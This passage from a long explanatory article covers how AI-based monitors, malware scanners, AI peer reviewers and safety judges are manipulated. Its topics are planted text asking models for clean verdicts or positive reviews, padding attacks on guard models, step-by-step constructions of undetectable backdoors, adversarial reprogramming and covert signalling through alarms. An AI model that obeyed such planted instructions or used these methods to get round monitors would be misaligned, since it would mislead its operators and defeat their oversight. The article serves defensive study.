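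The further check also has to differ from the first, because another language model with similar restrictions may refuse the same file. A program that looks for known malicious patterns won't refuse it, because it doesn't interpret the request, and neither will one that runs the file in an isolated environment and monitors what it does. These checks have their own weaknesses. For example, Tom's Hardware mentions that the June malware reportedly erased itself if it detected such an environment.

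Removing comments before the model reads a file would have defeated both the June text and GuardBreaker, but it wouldn't stop attackers for long. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) pointed out that a language model also reads variable names, which the computer treats only as labels.

Attackers can exploit the most careful response, which is to send every refusal to a person, because staff have time to read only so many alarms. At a refusal rate of 40%, a thousand harmless files with planted text would add 400 cases to the queue. If an automatic check with a false alarm rate of 1% came first, only about four of those 400 would reach a person. Cisco Talos warns that waiting for human review can give an intruder time to finish an attack. The system should hold a file until the further checks are complete, since malware that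 runs in the meantime can steal passwords within minutes.

The refusal can be useful evidence. Fetterman notes that text meant for a language model has to be readable, so defenders can search for it, and Cisco Talos does so to find new malware. If a script that claims to install a printer contains a request for help with a nuclear weapon, that is a good reason to inspect it more closely. But if the scanner classified every file containing such a request as malware, anyone able to insert one into a harmless file could get that file blocked, just as they could if the scanner failed closed.

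Operators can also reduce refusals. Cisco Talos recommends measuring how often a model refuses legitimate security work and sending the refused requests to a less restricted model on the organisation's own machines, much as Hugging Face did. A scanner only has to return a verdict, so it needs a rule against explaining weapons less than a public chatbot does. The less restricted model would be more likely to read the whole file, but it would also read any planted instruction to report the file as clean.

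## Files and answers that tell an AI judge what to report

An operator can see that an answer is missing when a scanner refuses to read a file, but a report that the file is clean looks normal. Some attackers have therefore planted text that explicitly asks for a clean verdict, which lets them dictate the report if the model complies.

### Malware that asks for a clean verdict

Skynet was the first known malware to give orders to AI security tools, according to Dark Reading's *And Now Malware That Tells AI to Ignore It?* (2025). Someone in the Netherlands uploaded it anonymously to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware, in early June 2025. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes it as a half-finished prototype that printed the data it collected instead of sending it to anyone. Its code included a few sentences telling any AI model that might read it to forget its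 instructions, take on an unrelated task and reply with a set phrase reporting no malware.

Researchers at Check Point, a security company, gave the file to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both ignored the planted text and continued their analysis. The researchers thought the text was clumsy and could only guess at the author's motive, so its failure is weak evidence about how better attempts would do. They expected many more attempts. After defenders started running suspicious files in isolated test environments, malware authors found hundreds of ways to evade those environments.

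The security company Koi found a milder version in a JavaScript package that stole passwords and access keys. One line, which the program never used, said that the code was legitimate and tested. Koi's scanner flagged the package because of that line, and Koi doesn't know whether the line fooled any other tool. The package had nearly 17,000 downloads and stayed available for almost two years after a security project identified an older version as malicious. This doesn't show that the trick worked, because the site hosting the package hadn't removed even the version known to be malicious.

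StepSecurity, another security company, reports that the attackers behind the malicious Python packages of June 2026 also put text at the top of the malware's JavaScript file telling language models to ignore the code below it, classify the package as verified and clean, and write a reassuring security report. Socket and Raj described text in the same campaign that seemed designed to cause a refusal, so the attackers may have used more than one version of the text. StepSecurity does not name any scanner that followed these instructions.

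Attackers may find it easier to make a model refuse than to make it give a false verdict. In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026) gave several models a related file whose planted text was meant only to trigger a refusal. Every Claude setup stopped, as did Gemini when accessed through its API. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the malware and the planted text.

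### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Better measurements exist for peer review, in which other scientists assess a research paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Some of these reviewers now have a language model write the review. Like a malware scanner, the model reads a document from someone who wants a particular verdict. It then writes a score and several paragraphs of assessment.

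In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reporters found 17 preprints (papers published online before review) with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The instructions, in white or tiny text that people would not notice, were to praise the paper or not to mention its weaknesses. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) counted 18 such papers. Some contained a one-line command and others a detailed scheme for evaluating the paper.

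One author planned to withdraw the affected paper. Another defended the hidden text as a test for AI-written reviews, which many publishers ban. Lin regards the practice as misconduct. The defence would be more convincing if the author had hidden a neutral instruction, such as one to include an unusual phrase, which would expose AI-written reviews just as well without improving the paper's score.

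A positive review of a paper with hidden instructions doesn't prove that the instructions worked, because the model might have praised the paper anyway. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that simple hidden text could raise acceptance rates to as much as 100%, but many models recommended accepting more than 95% of papers without it. *Publish to Perish* (2025) reports a small test with GPT-4o and two papers that a conference had rejected. The model ignored an instruction to leave out negatives. Its reviews were positive, but it had already given both papers average scores of at least 8 before anyone added the hidden text.

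In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem by counting only papers that a model had first scored below 8 out of 10. They tested 12 models on 898 papers from three conferences. They hid the instruction by altering a font so that people saw an ordinary notice while the model received different text. The table shows how many of the low-scoring papers then received at least 8, with the lowest and highest results across the three conferences.

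| Model | Low-scoring papers raised to 8 or more |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26–94% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63–69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0–8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3–5% |

The range for GPT-4o-mini shows that the result can depend heavily on the papers as well as the model. The wording of the instruction mattered even more. In further tests on Gemini 3 Flash, the most effective instruction almost completely controlled the outcome, while others had much less effect.

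Reviews sometimes became less critical even when their scores did not change. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely raised a low-scoring paper to 8, but about 40% of its reviews contained fewer negative remarks after the researchers added the hidden text. Some of that may be chance, because small changes in the input can alter how many criticisms a model lists. If the effect is real, anyone checking only the scores would miss it.

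### Phrases planted by conference organisers

In 2026 the organisers of ICML, a large machine learning conference, used hidden instructions to catch reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. For each paper, they picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and added hidden text telling any language model to include both in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models included both phrases more than 80% of the time.

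The organisers found 795 reviews that broke the agreement, about 1% of all reviews, and checked each one by hand. They rejected 497 papers submitted by the reviewers responsible. The method mostly caught people who had pasted a model's review without changing it, so they had either missed the planted phrases or not read the review.

In this measured case, outsiders controlled some of the words in a free-text report, but they chose only two phrases and didn't try to change the verdict. A model might be more willing to include a harmless phrase than to call a bad paper good, so the success rate can't be applied directly to malware containing instructions to report it as clean.

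NeurIPS, another large conference, tried something similar that year and accidentally showed how planted text can get innocent authors blamed. Sören Auer, a reviewer, found hidden instructions in a paper, assumed its authors had put them there, and initially rejected it, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Auer withdrew the accusation after finding hidden instructions in a second paper. The organisers told reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the authors. Cohen sensibly recommends treating planted text in a file as a warning sign, but the text doesn't show who planted it.

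### How far AI judges move

Developers also use AI models to grade other models' answers for safety. These AI judges produce the scores in many safety tests, and some also work as guard models. An attacker can add text to a harmful answer to get the judge to mark it safe.

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four purpose-built judges on 100 answers, half of them harmful. It tried three changes to the answers that left the harmful content in place. One added a request for a "safe" verdict, another put harmless text before and after the answer, and the third put harmless text only after it. The table gives the share of harmful answers that each judge missed.

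| Judge | No attack | Request for a "safe" verdict | Most effective of the three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 6% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 100% |

Asking for the verdict hardly worked on these judges, though it worked on a small general-purpose judge. Harmless padding did much more damage. WildGuard had been the most accurate of the four, but with padding it marked all 100 answers safe. Its false alarm rate fell from 12% to zero, which would look like an improvement to anyone who didn't check its misses. The HarmBench classifier held up best in the main test, but it missed 94% of harmful answers when the padding was much longer.

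*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) compared three kinds of judge: five general language models from the GPT and GLM families; two purpose-built classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2; and Jev, a system made by the company TypeSafe that answers questions set in advance and returns only probabilities. The researchers gave these systems the same attack text on up to four tasks, with 100 cases in each test. They also resubmitted unaltered cases to measure how often each judge changed its verdict without an attack, because an attack that changes no more verdicts than that may have had no effect.

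The largest change was in Llama Guard 3, a purpose-built classifier. It missed 62% of the phishing emails it had previously caught when a sentence in the email claimed that the email was only a training example. Llama Guard 3 had caught only 52 of 100 emails before the attack, so the 62% represents about 32 emails. The same attack had no effect on Jev and made the language models miss between 0% and 28%. A similar sentence had the opposite effect on Prompt Guard 2, another purpose-built classifier, which flagged more malicious content when its task was to find planted instructions.

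Current language models also made mistakes when phishing emails contained fake results from earlier security checks. GPT-6 Astra let through 33% of the emails it had previously flagged, Jev let through 29%, and the GLM judges let through 8–11%. On harmful chatbot requests, where the judges had clearer rules to apply, the same kinds of fake results got nothing past Jev. Commands to ignore the question fooled none of the six systems the researchers tried them on.

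### Were forced "unsafe" verdicts tested too?

Eiras and colleagues only tried to get harmful answers marked safe. Li, Huang and colleagues tried the reverse by adding a single sentence to harmless requests. The GLM judges then held back 19–31% of these requests, up from 9–12%, but the sentence had no clear effect on Jev or the GPT judges. Holding back a request could mean sending it to a person for review, so this attack was closer to alarm flooding than to framing.

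Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, tested both directions more fully. They added fixed pieces of text before or after 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals, without editing the originals. Six pieces made harmful answers sound safer, and three made refusals sound dangerous. In the worst case, GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", and Llama Guard 4 changed up to 12.3%. None of the seven AI judges changed more than 2.3% of its correct "safe" verdicts to "unsafe".

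The researchers tried only three pieces of text to force alarms and tuned none of them to a particular judge, so these results don't show that forcing an alarm is ten times harder. When Shi and colleagues tuned altered pictures to individual guard models, they forced false alarms around 80% of the time. Judges also differ in what fools them. The text that worked best on Llama Guard 4 changed only 1% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, and none worked on gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, another guard model.

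Asking the same judge again helped little. Taking the majority of three verdicts reduced GPT-4o-mini's worst result only from 19.9% to 18.2%, because the model usually repeated its mistake.

### What the output format allows

An attacker who fully controls a monitor that picks from a fixed list of labels can only choose which label it gives. A "fraud" label may still get an innocent person's account suspended, but the attacker can't make the monitor invent a motive or name an accomplice.

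An attacker who dictates an AI judge's written summary could hide malware by claiming that a suspicious block of code checks the user's licence, which gives the analyst a reason to stop looking. The attacker could also frame a colleague by describing a conversation that never took place. A person who reads only the summary may find it more persuasive than a bare label because it seems to include evidence. If another AI system reads the summary, the dictated text could also contain new instructions for that system.

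Carlini and Wagner had already shown in 2018 that an attacker could make a speech recognition system transcribe a whole sentence of the attacker's choice, but the attack required searching for a suitable change to the sound. Asking a language model for the sentence takes much less work, though the model may ignore the request, as both models did with Skynet.

A numeric score gives an attacker more control than a label but less than a paragraph, because the attacker can choose how serious the case looks but can't explain why. Showing staff only broad bands such as "low", "medium" and "high" would give the attacker fewer options, though an attacker who reached the top band could still trigger the harshest response.

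An operator can also ask the judge for both a label and an explanation, and let only the label trigger automatic action. A dictated explanation then can't directly get an account suspended, but it can still mislead the person who reviews the case. To check the explanation, the reviewer needs evidence that the attacker can't alter.

A restricted format limits what an attacker can dictate but does not necessarily make the monitor harder to fool. Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Decision*, cite an earlier finding that planted instructions got Jev to choose the attacker's answer in only 1.8% of cases. They then tried persuasion instead of commands, adding up to ten comments to each case. A second AI model rejected any comment that gave an order, claimed authority or added a fact about the case, leaving only arguments about how to interpret the facts already there.

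This attack reversed 34.7% of Jev's correct decisions and between 47% and 67% of those made by five other models that give fixed types of answer. These figures are only roughly comparable with the 1.8% from the earlier test, because Wang and colleagues counted any wrong answer, while the earlier test counted only the one the attacker wanted. This difference doesn't matter for yes-or-no questions, where the only wrong answer is the one the attacker wants.

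### Keeping instructions apart from content

The usual advice is to mark the file clearly as material to inspect and tell the model not to obey anything inside it. Li, Huang and colleagues did part of this in their comparison by putting the language models' instructions in a separate message and enclosing the content in tags. Fake check results still caused GPT-6 Astra to pass a third of the phishing emails it had previously flagged. The tags didn't prevent every attack, and the researchers did not repeat the test without them, so it is unclear whether they prevented any.

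Better instructions can help a great deal. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a stricter grading prompt that told it to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and judge only whether the answer contained usable harmful content. The most effective attack then changed 1.7% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts, down from 19.9%. The original prompt had already warned about the trick this attack used, so a warning alone was not enough. However, the texts were fixed, and an attacker who knew about the stricter prompt could look for others.

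The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test of 15 attacks and 7 defences on 12 models, in which changing only the prompt template altered a judge's resistance by up to 40 percentage points. One of the two most effective defences broke up the input text in an unusual way, which made the judge less accurate on ordinary content. The other used a language model to look for attacks, which required more computing.

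Two defences from 2025, StruQ and SecAlign, train the model itself to follow the operator's instructions and ignore any in the content. Li, Huang and colleagues mention both but don't test them on the judges in their comparison. A model that perfectly ignored planted commands could still be vulnerable to persuasion. The comments that changed Jev's decisions contained no commands, and the fake check results looked like information about the email. A monitor has to read such material to do its job, so even if it separates instructions from content, it still has to judge how reliable the content is.

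Wang and colleagues approach that problem by separating trusted from untrusted sources. Let s₀ be the original record of a case, A the additions from people authorised to change it, and U the comments from everyone else. An ordinary system asks the model M to decide on all three together. Their defence, the Provenance Gate, uses

M(s₀, A)

as the final decision and holds back any change that appears only when U is included. U is not part of this calculation, so outsiders' comments can't affect the final decision, however persuasive they are. This prevents both misses and forced false alarms that depend on those comments. In tests, the gate blocked every attack that the researchers replayed, required at most one extra query to the model, and still accepted authorised changes.

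The gate doesn't correct mistakes the model makes on the trusted record. It also holds back changes prompted by outsiders who are right. If a customer comments that a thief has taken over an account, the decision can't change until an authorised source confirms the takeover. An operator could have staff review every change the gate holds back, but attackers could then flood the reviewers with persuasive comments.

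The larger limitation is that the gate needs a record the attacker can't alter. A system that handles support tickets may have one, such as the company's own log of payments. A malware scanner usually doesn't, because the person being checked supplies the whole file. An AI reviewer of research papers has the same problem, since removing everything the authors wrote would leave nothing to review.

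## Hidden backdoors and reprogramming: choosing the output for every input

Most attackers described so far had to find a weakness in a monitor someone else had built. A company that trains the monitor can build in a secret weakness. Many operators buy or download their monitors, so they have to trust the supplier.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a model's supplier can hide a backdoor in it. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The classifier does well on every test the bank runs, but the company has kept a secret key. With the key, it can work out a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, that gets the loan approved. The company could sell these changes to applicants or, if the classifier were a malware scanner,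 to malware authors.

A hidden mechanism like this is a backdoor, and it gives whoever holds the key full control of a two-label monitor. They get one answer by leaving the content alone and the other by applying the key. This works even when the monitor misjudges unaltered content, because the backdoor reverses the answer the monitor would have given.

### A signature that reverses the answer

The first construction works on any classifier h. It uses digital signatures, which normally prove who wrote a message. The signer makes a signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Without the secret key, nobody can forge a signature for a new message in a practical amount of time, even after seeing many valid ones.

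The supplier builds and uses the backdoor in four steps:

1. Generate a secret signing key and a public checking key.
2. Treat every input x as a message m followed by a remainder z. In a loan application, z could consist of details too small to matter.
3. Add a signature check to the classifier. If z is not a valid signature of m, the classifier answers h(x) as usual. If z is valid, the check takes over and reverses the answer.
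4. To reverse the answer on a particular input, sign m with the secret key and put the signature in place of z.

Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, so the backdoor doesn't reduce the classifier's accuracy. The check can also produce any other output the supplier wants. On a monitor with several labels, the supplier could therefore force an alarm and choose which violation it reports.

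This backdoor is also "non-replicable", meaning that seeing altered inputs does not help anyone make new ones, so a malware author who bought one altered file would have to pay again for the next.

### What "undetectable" means

A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The guarantee also depends on what the buyer can examine, and Goldwasser and colleagues give a different construction for each case.

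| | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Works on | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer |
| Undetectable to a buyer who has | Query (black-box) access | Full (white-box) access, including the training data |
| Assumes | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Someone who sees an input before and after the change | Cannot alter another input | Learns the key |

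A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography assumes that such functions exist. A buyer with full access might notice the signature check among the weights, since the construction is not designed to hide it, but still could not find an input that triggers it.

The random-feature backdoor hides even from a buyer who reads every weight. It applies to a training method called random Fourier features, which produces classifiers of the form

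h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ).

The method draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and trains only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest supplier draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution that depends on a secret direction k. For nearly every i, gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus one half, so adding k to an input shifts nearly every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), those terms change sign, and so does the sum, which reverses the answer.

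The supplier can use exactly the training program and data the buyer asked for and tamper only with the random numbers. Detecting the tampering would require solving the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, the regular grids of points used in much of the newest cryptography. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for another kind of one-layer network, based on the difficulty of sparse PCA, a statistical problem.

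### Why testing cannot rule out a backdoor

Suppose a training method produces classifiers that no small change to an input can fool. If a supplier can plant an undetectable backdoor in that method, the resulting classifier will pass every efficient test that an honest one passes, even though a small change to any input can reverse its answer. Testing can therefore find weaknesses in a classifier from an untrusted supplier, but it can't prove that there are none. Researchers have measured how often outsiders' attacks on guard models and AI judges succeed, but a supplier with a key to the backdoor may be able to do much more.

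*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) builds a working version of the full-access construction with two ordinary Python libraries, so the attack needs no special cryptographic software. Statistical tests in the paper detected no difference between backdoored and clean models. These tests are weaker evidence of undetectability than the proof, since a better test might detect a difference.

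The key to the random-feature backdoor may give the supplier no advantage over other attackers, even though the tampering is undetectable. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the supplier's. This objection does not apply to the signature backdoor.

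Bogdanov and colleagues built their own backdoor, which does give its owner an advantage. It works on deep networks whose first layer is random and greatly compresses the input. The owner knows a vector z such that x and x + z get almost the same output, however different the two inputs look. Even someone with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the backdoored network from a normal one. The backdoor could help an attacker cause missed detections or false alarms, but it does not give full control, because the owner gets a second input with almost the same output and does not choose that output.

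### Whether the assumptions survived 2026

AI systems produced several results in 2026 that affect cryptography and could therefore affect the proofs. In October, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would break every one-way function, and with them the signature backdoor. The new algorithm is faster than exponential, but nobody has shown that it runs in polynomial time, so the assumption that one-way functions exist still stands.

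Researchers challenged the lattice assumption more directly. In August Daniel Simon claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems. By 15 August three other researchers had proved that it could not work, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026). In November Smart used ChatGPT to derive a faster attack on some related problems (*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, 2026). The attack relies on a theorem from other preprints, and Smart presents the work as an exposition, not a practical attack.

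On 30 November, Anthropic published quantum algorithms, found by a Claude model, for lattices with a special repeating structure. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on their running time, which grows as n^O(log n), where n measures the size of the repeating structure. This is only slightly faster than polynomial growth, but the running time also grows exponentially with the lattice's rank, roughly the number of structured blocks in it. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

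They also don't affect the backdoor proof, which relies on problems about arbitrary lattices being hard to solve. According to a report that Tsai quotes, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on lattices without the special structure.

Two days after Anthropic's announcement, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to cryptography that resists quantum computers. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI then explained that the agency was referring to separate weaknesses their researchers had found. The companies have not disclosed these weaknesses, so outsiders can't check whether they affect the backdoor. As of 5 December, there was no public record of anyone breaking encryption in use.

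If the lattice assumption failed, a test for the random-feature backdoor might become possible, which would help buyers of classifiers. The signature backdoor would survive, because a supplier could use signatures that don't depend on lattices.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer who can't detect a backdoor might still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues considered three ways of doing so, all with serious limits:

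- **Proof of honest training.** The supplier could prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed program. The buyer would also have to provide or verify the random numbers, and producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. It also doesn't help a buyer who needs the supplier's expertise to choose the program.
- **Further training.** The buyer could train the classifier a little more in the hope of disrupting the backdoor. But a supplier can rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same answers and further training by the standard method, gradient descent, leaves it completely unchanged.
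- **Smoothing.** The buyer could add random noise to each input several times and average the answers. This works if the noise is much larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. More noise makes the classifier less accurate, and a supplier who knows the amount of noise can design a backdoor that uses a larger change.

Two of the same researchers and two others proposed a better method in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024). They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives a wrong answer for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y safely, the user picks a random number u and asks the program for x + u, then for y − u, and then for the sum of the two answers. The u cancels out, leaving x + y. The chance that at least one of the three answers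 is wrong is less than 45%, so the most common result over many attempts is almost certainly right.

This works because the questions are random, so an attacker can't arrange for most of them to get corrupted answers. But in smoothing, every question is close to the original input, so a supplier who wants to protect one file can corrupt all the answers around it without noticeably lowering the classifier's overall accuracy.

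The proofs apply only when the true answers follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. Addition follows one, so x + y can be recovered from other sums. Nobody knows a comparable rule that would let an operator work out whether a file is malware from the verdicts on random files. The proofs therefore offer little immediate help with safety monitors.

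### From small networks to guard models

The full-access proof covers networks far simpler than a modern guard model. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the idea to image classifiers that people use. Their attacker changes the weights of a finished classifier so that a small alteration to any picture produces a label chosen in advance. On a standard collection of small photos, the attack worked 93.5% to 99.6% of the time on three types of network. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing, and further training did not reliably remove the backdoor. The attack lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

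The proof compares the backdoored classifier with a clean copy that has random noise added to its weights, so it does not show that the changes are hidden from someone who has the original. Anyone can upload a model to a public site such as Hugging Face, but an operator who downloads a guard model can catch a tampered version by comparing the file with the developer's own copy. This does not help if the original developer is dishonest.

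For language models, the closest theoretical result uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for scrambling programs. Choudhary and colleagues note that this technique could hide backdoors in any neural network but is still impractical. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) describes a practical attack without such a proof. The attacker edits the weights of a language model trained to refuse harmful requests, aiming to make it comply with requests that contain a trigger and refuse the rest as usual. The attack needs only a small number of examples from public datasets.

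This attack targets a chatbot's own refusals, so its results don't show how well a backdoor would work in a separate guard. But most guards are language models too, and someone able to edit a guard's weights could try to make a trigger produce the verdict "safe". If that worked, the operator would see normal results in every test that lacked the trigger.

Some backdoors need no altered content. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues imagine a supplier that trains a fraud detector for the US tax authority and gives it two secret lists. The detector always passes returns from people on one list and usually flags returns from people on the other. The supplier can cause missed detections for its friends and false alarms against its enemies, who have no altered file to show as evidence.

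An attacker who can only poison the training data is weaker than the supplier. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a backdoor planted only through the labels of training examples can't have the one-sided secrecy of a digital signature. If the model can learn from m labelled examples which inputs should trigger the backdoor, a defender with m similar examples can learn this too by running the same training. Experiments on four language models were consistent with this result.

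The defender still needs examples of the trigger, which may be hard to get before an attack. The proof also doesn't apply to a supplier who edits the weights or tampers with the random numbers. An operator who trains a guard on outside data therefore has a better chance of working out a backdoor's rule than one who accepts a finished guard from an untrusted supplier.

### Making a classifier answer a different question

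Outsiders can sometimes gain another kind of control over a classifier through adversarial reprogramming, without a key or access to its training. The attacker makes the same change to every input, and the classifier then computes answers to the attacker's own question. The attacker doesn't have to know which answer they want for each input, as they would with a backdoor.

Let F be the classifier and G the function the attacker wants to compute. The attacker looks for two simple conversions, h_in and h_out, such that

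G(x) ≈ h_out(F(h_in(x))).

Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, tried this on six networks that sort photos into 1,000 categories. h_in put a small picture x in the middle of a large patterned frame, and h_out translated the network's labels with a fixed table. In one task, the network had to count white squares, with the label "white shark" meaning three squares and "ostrich" meaning ten. The researchers had full access to the networks and used it to find the frame that gave the most correct answers.

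| Task given to the six trained networks | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Counting squares, from 1 to 10 | 97.6–99.99% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 95.0–97.5% |
| Recognising digits with the pixels shuffled | 96.8–97.2% |
| Sorting small photos into ten categories | 58.6–69.1% |

The networks still succeeded when the digits' pixels were shuffled to remove any resemblance to ordinary photos, so their success was not just due to similarity between the two tasks. Training a network to resist small malicious changes gave almost no protection, perhaps because the frame was a large change.

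Simple classifiers that only add up weighted features are immune to reprogramming. Their score is v·x + w·p, where x is the input, p is the attacker's program (the frame, in these experiments), and v and w are fixed weights. Changing p shifts every score by the same amount and doesn't change how the classifier weighs x. An attacker can still force false alarms by choosing a p that pushes every input over the threshold.

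### The dispute over untrained networks

Elsayed and colleagues also tried to make six networks with random weights recognise digits. Five reached only 10% to 45% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%, but the other reached 93%. They concluded that the original training matters, but suggested that the random weights might have been badly scaled.

Englert and Lazić (2022) found evidence for the scaling explanation in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*. Many networks contain layers that keep numbers within a useful range, but in an untrained network these layers have no effect by default. After they set these layers using a batch of random images, six untrained networks recognised between 72% and 92% of digits. These results also benefited from blending each digit with the program instead of framing it. Training seems to matter less than it first appeared to, though the trained networks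 still did better.

Englert and Lazić also proved that training can sometimes prevent reprogramming. They studied small two-label networks trained for a very long time on data with two clearly separated classes. For a broad set of new tasks, no program could do much better than guessing, and choosing a different translation of the labels in advance did not help. Real monitors are larger and have messier training data, so the proof does not show that they are safe.

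### Reprogramming a monitor with two labels

A monitor that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" gives the attacker one bit per query, which is enough for any yes-or-no question. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018) took networks that judged whether English film reviews were positive or negative and made them do the same for Arabic tweets, by replacing the tweets' words with English words according to a learned table.

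| Type of network | Trained on the tweets | Reprogrammed, full access | Reprogrammed, labels only | Untrained, full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 87.3% | 88.3% | 80.8% | 50.5% |
| Two-way LSTM | 88.8% | 86.8% | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Convolutional | 88.0% | 87.0% | 84.0% | 84.3% |

An attacker who saw only the label did almost as well as one with full access, so hiding a monitor's score and parameters would not prevent this attack. The untrained networks again gave mixed results.

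In this method, the new task can't have more labels than the original one. An attacker could still use a two-label monitor to recognise ten digits by asking it four yes-or-no questions about each picture, with a different program for each question, because four yes-or-no answers have 16 possible combinations. If each answer were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all four would be right about 81% of the time.

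Reprogramming is less useful than a backdoor for getting a particular file passed or flagged. The conversion h_in can change the content completely, as it did with the tweets, but a malware author needs the program to keep working. The change also affects only inputs that contain it, so the monitor still classifies everyone else's files normally. Elsayed and colleagues expected attackers to gain mainly free computing, for example by making a company's photo classifier solve the puzzles that keep out automated accounts.

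An attacker who reprogrammed a safety monitor would also set off an alarm whenever the answer to the question was "unsafe". If half the answers were "unsafe", a service that bans users after repeated violations might soon close the attacker's account. Learning a program from labels alone also takes many queries, and an operator could look for suspicious patterns among them. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) tests such a defence, borrowed from work on attacks that cause misses.

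## Alarms used to send a message

If one person can make a monitor raise an alarm and another can see the result, they can agree on a code and use the alarms to communicate. Attackers usually want a verdict to have some effect, such as letting a file through or getting a rival's request blocked, but these two don't need to care what happens to the content. Nobody has publicly documented this with a safety monitor. However, attackers can already force alarms, and researchers have extracted secrets by watching what the filters around AI models block.

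### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives private data to a program that somebody else wrote. The customer needs the program's results but doesn't want the data leaked to the program's owner. Unlike wrong results, a leak usually leaves the customer no evidence.

A program that can't write files or send messages can still leak data. The owner has to see a bill, and the program can hide data in the amount. It can also vary how hard it works, which changes the machine's speed in a way another program on it can detect. Lampson called routes of the second kind covert channels, because they are "not intended for information transfer at all". The term now covers any way to pass information through something not meant to carry it, a broader meaning than Lampson's.

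In one of Lampson's examples, a file lock works much like a monitor. Some systems use such locks to stop one program from reading a file while another is writing to it. The sender opens a file or leaves it closed. The receiver then tries to open it and reads a refusal as 1 and success as 0, so the lock carries the message even though it is working correctly.

Lampson's full remedy was to let the customer determine everything the program could vary. If the customer can calculate the bill in advance from published prices, the owner learns nothing new from the amount. This doesn't work for a safety monitor, because a verdict that everyone knows in advance is useless. The operator has to use Lampson's partial remedy instead and limit how much information gets through.

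### Who can see a verdict

The most obvious observer is the user who gets a refusal. Fixed messages let an operator count a guard's blocks, and they are just as useful to an outsider. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a study of guards that check pictures, identified the guard's blocks from the stored replies alone. In *MobileCybench* (2026), which tested how well AI agents find security flaws in phone apps, the provider's block appeared as a fixed error message.

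Changing the wording of a response may not hide a guard's verdict. *Behind the Refusal* (Hackett and Garraghan, 2026) studies how to tell from a system's behaviour whether a guard has intervened. The security company Mindgard describes a method that compares status codes, recurring phrases and response times. The codes and phrases were the most reliable signs. Timing was less reliable because even a chatbot without a guard sometimes gives a short answer to a malicious request.

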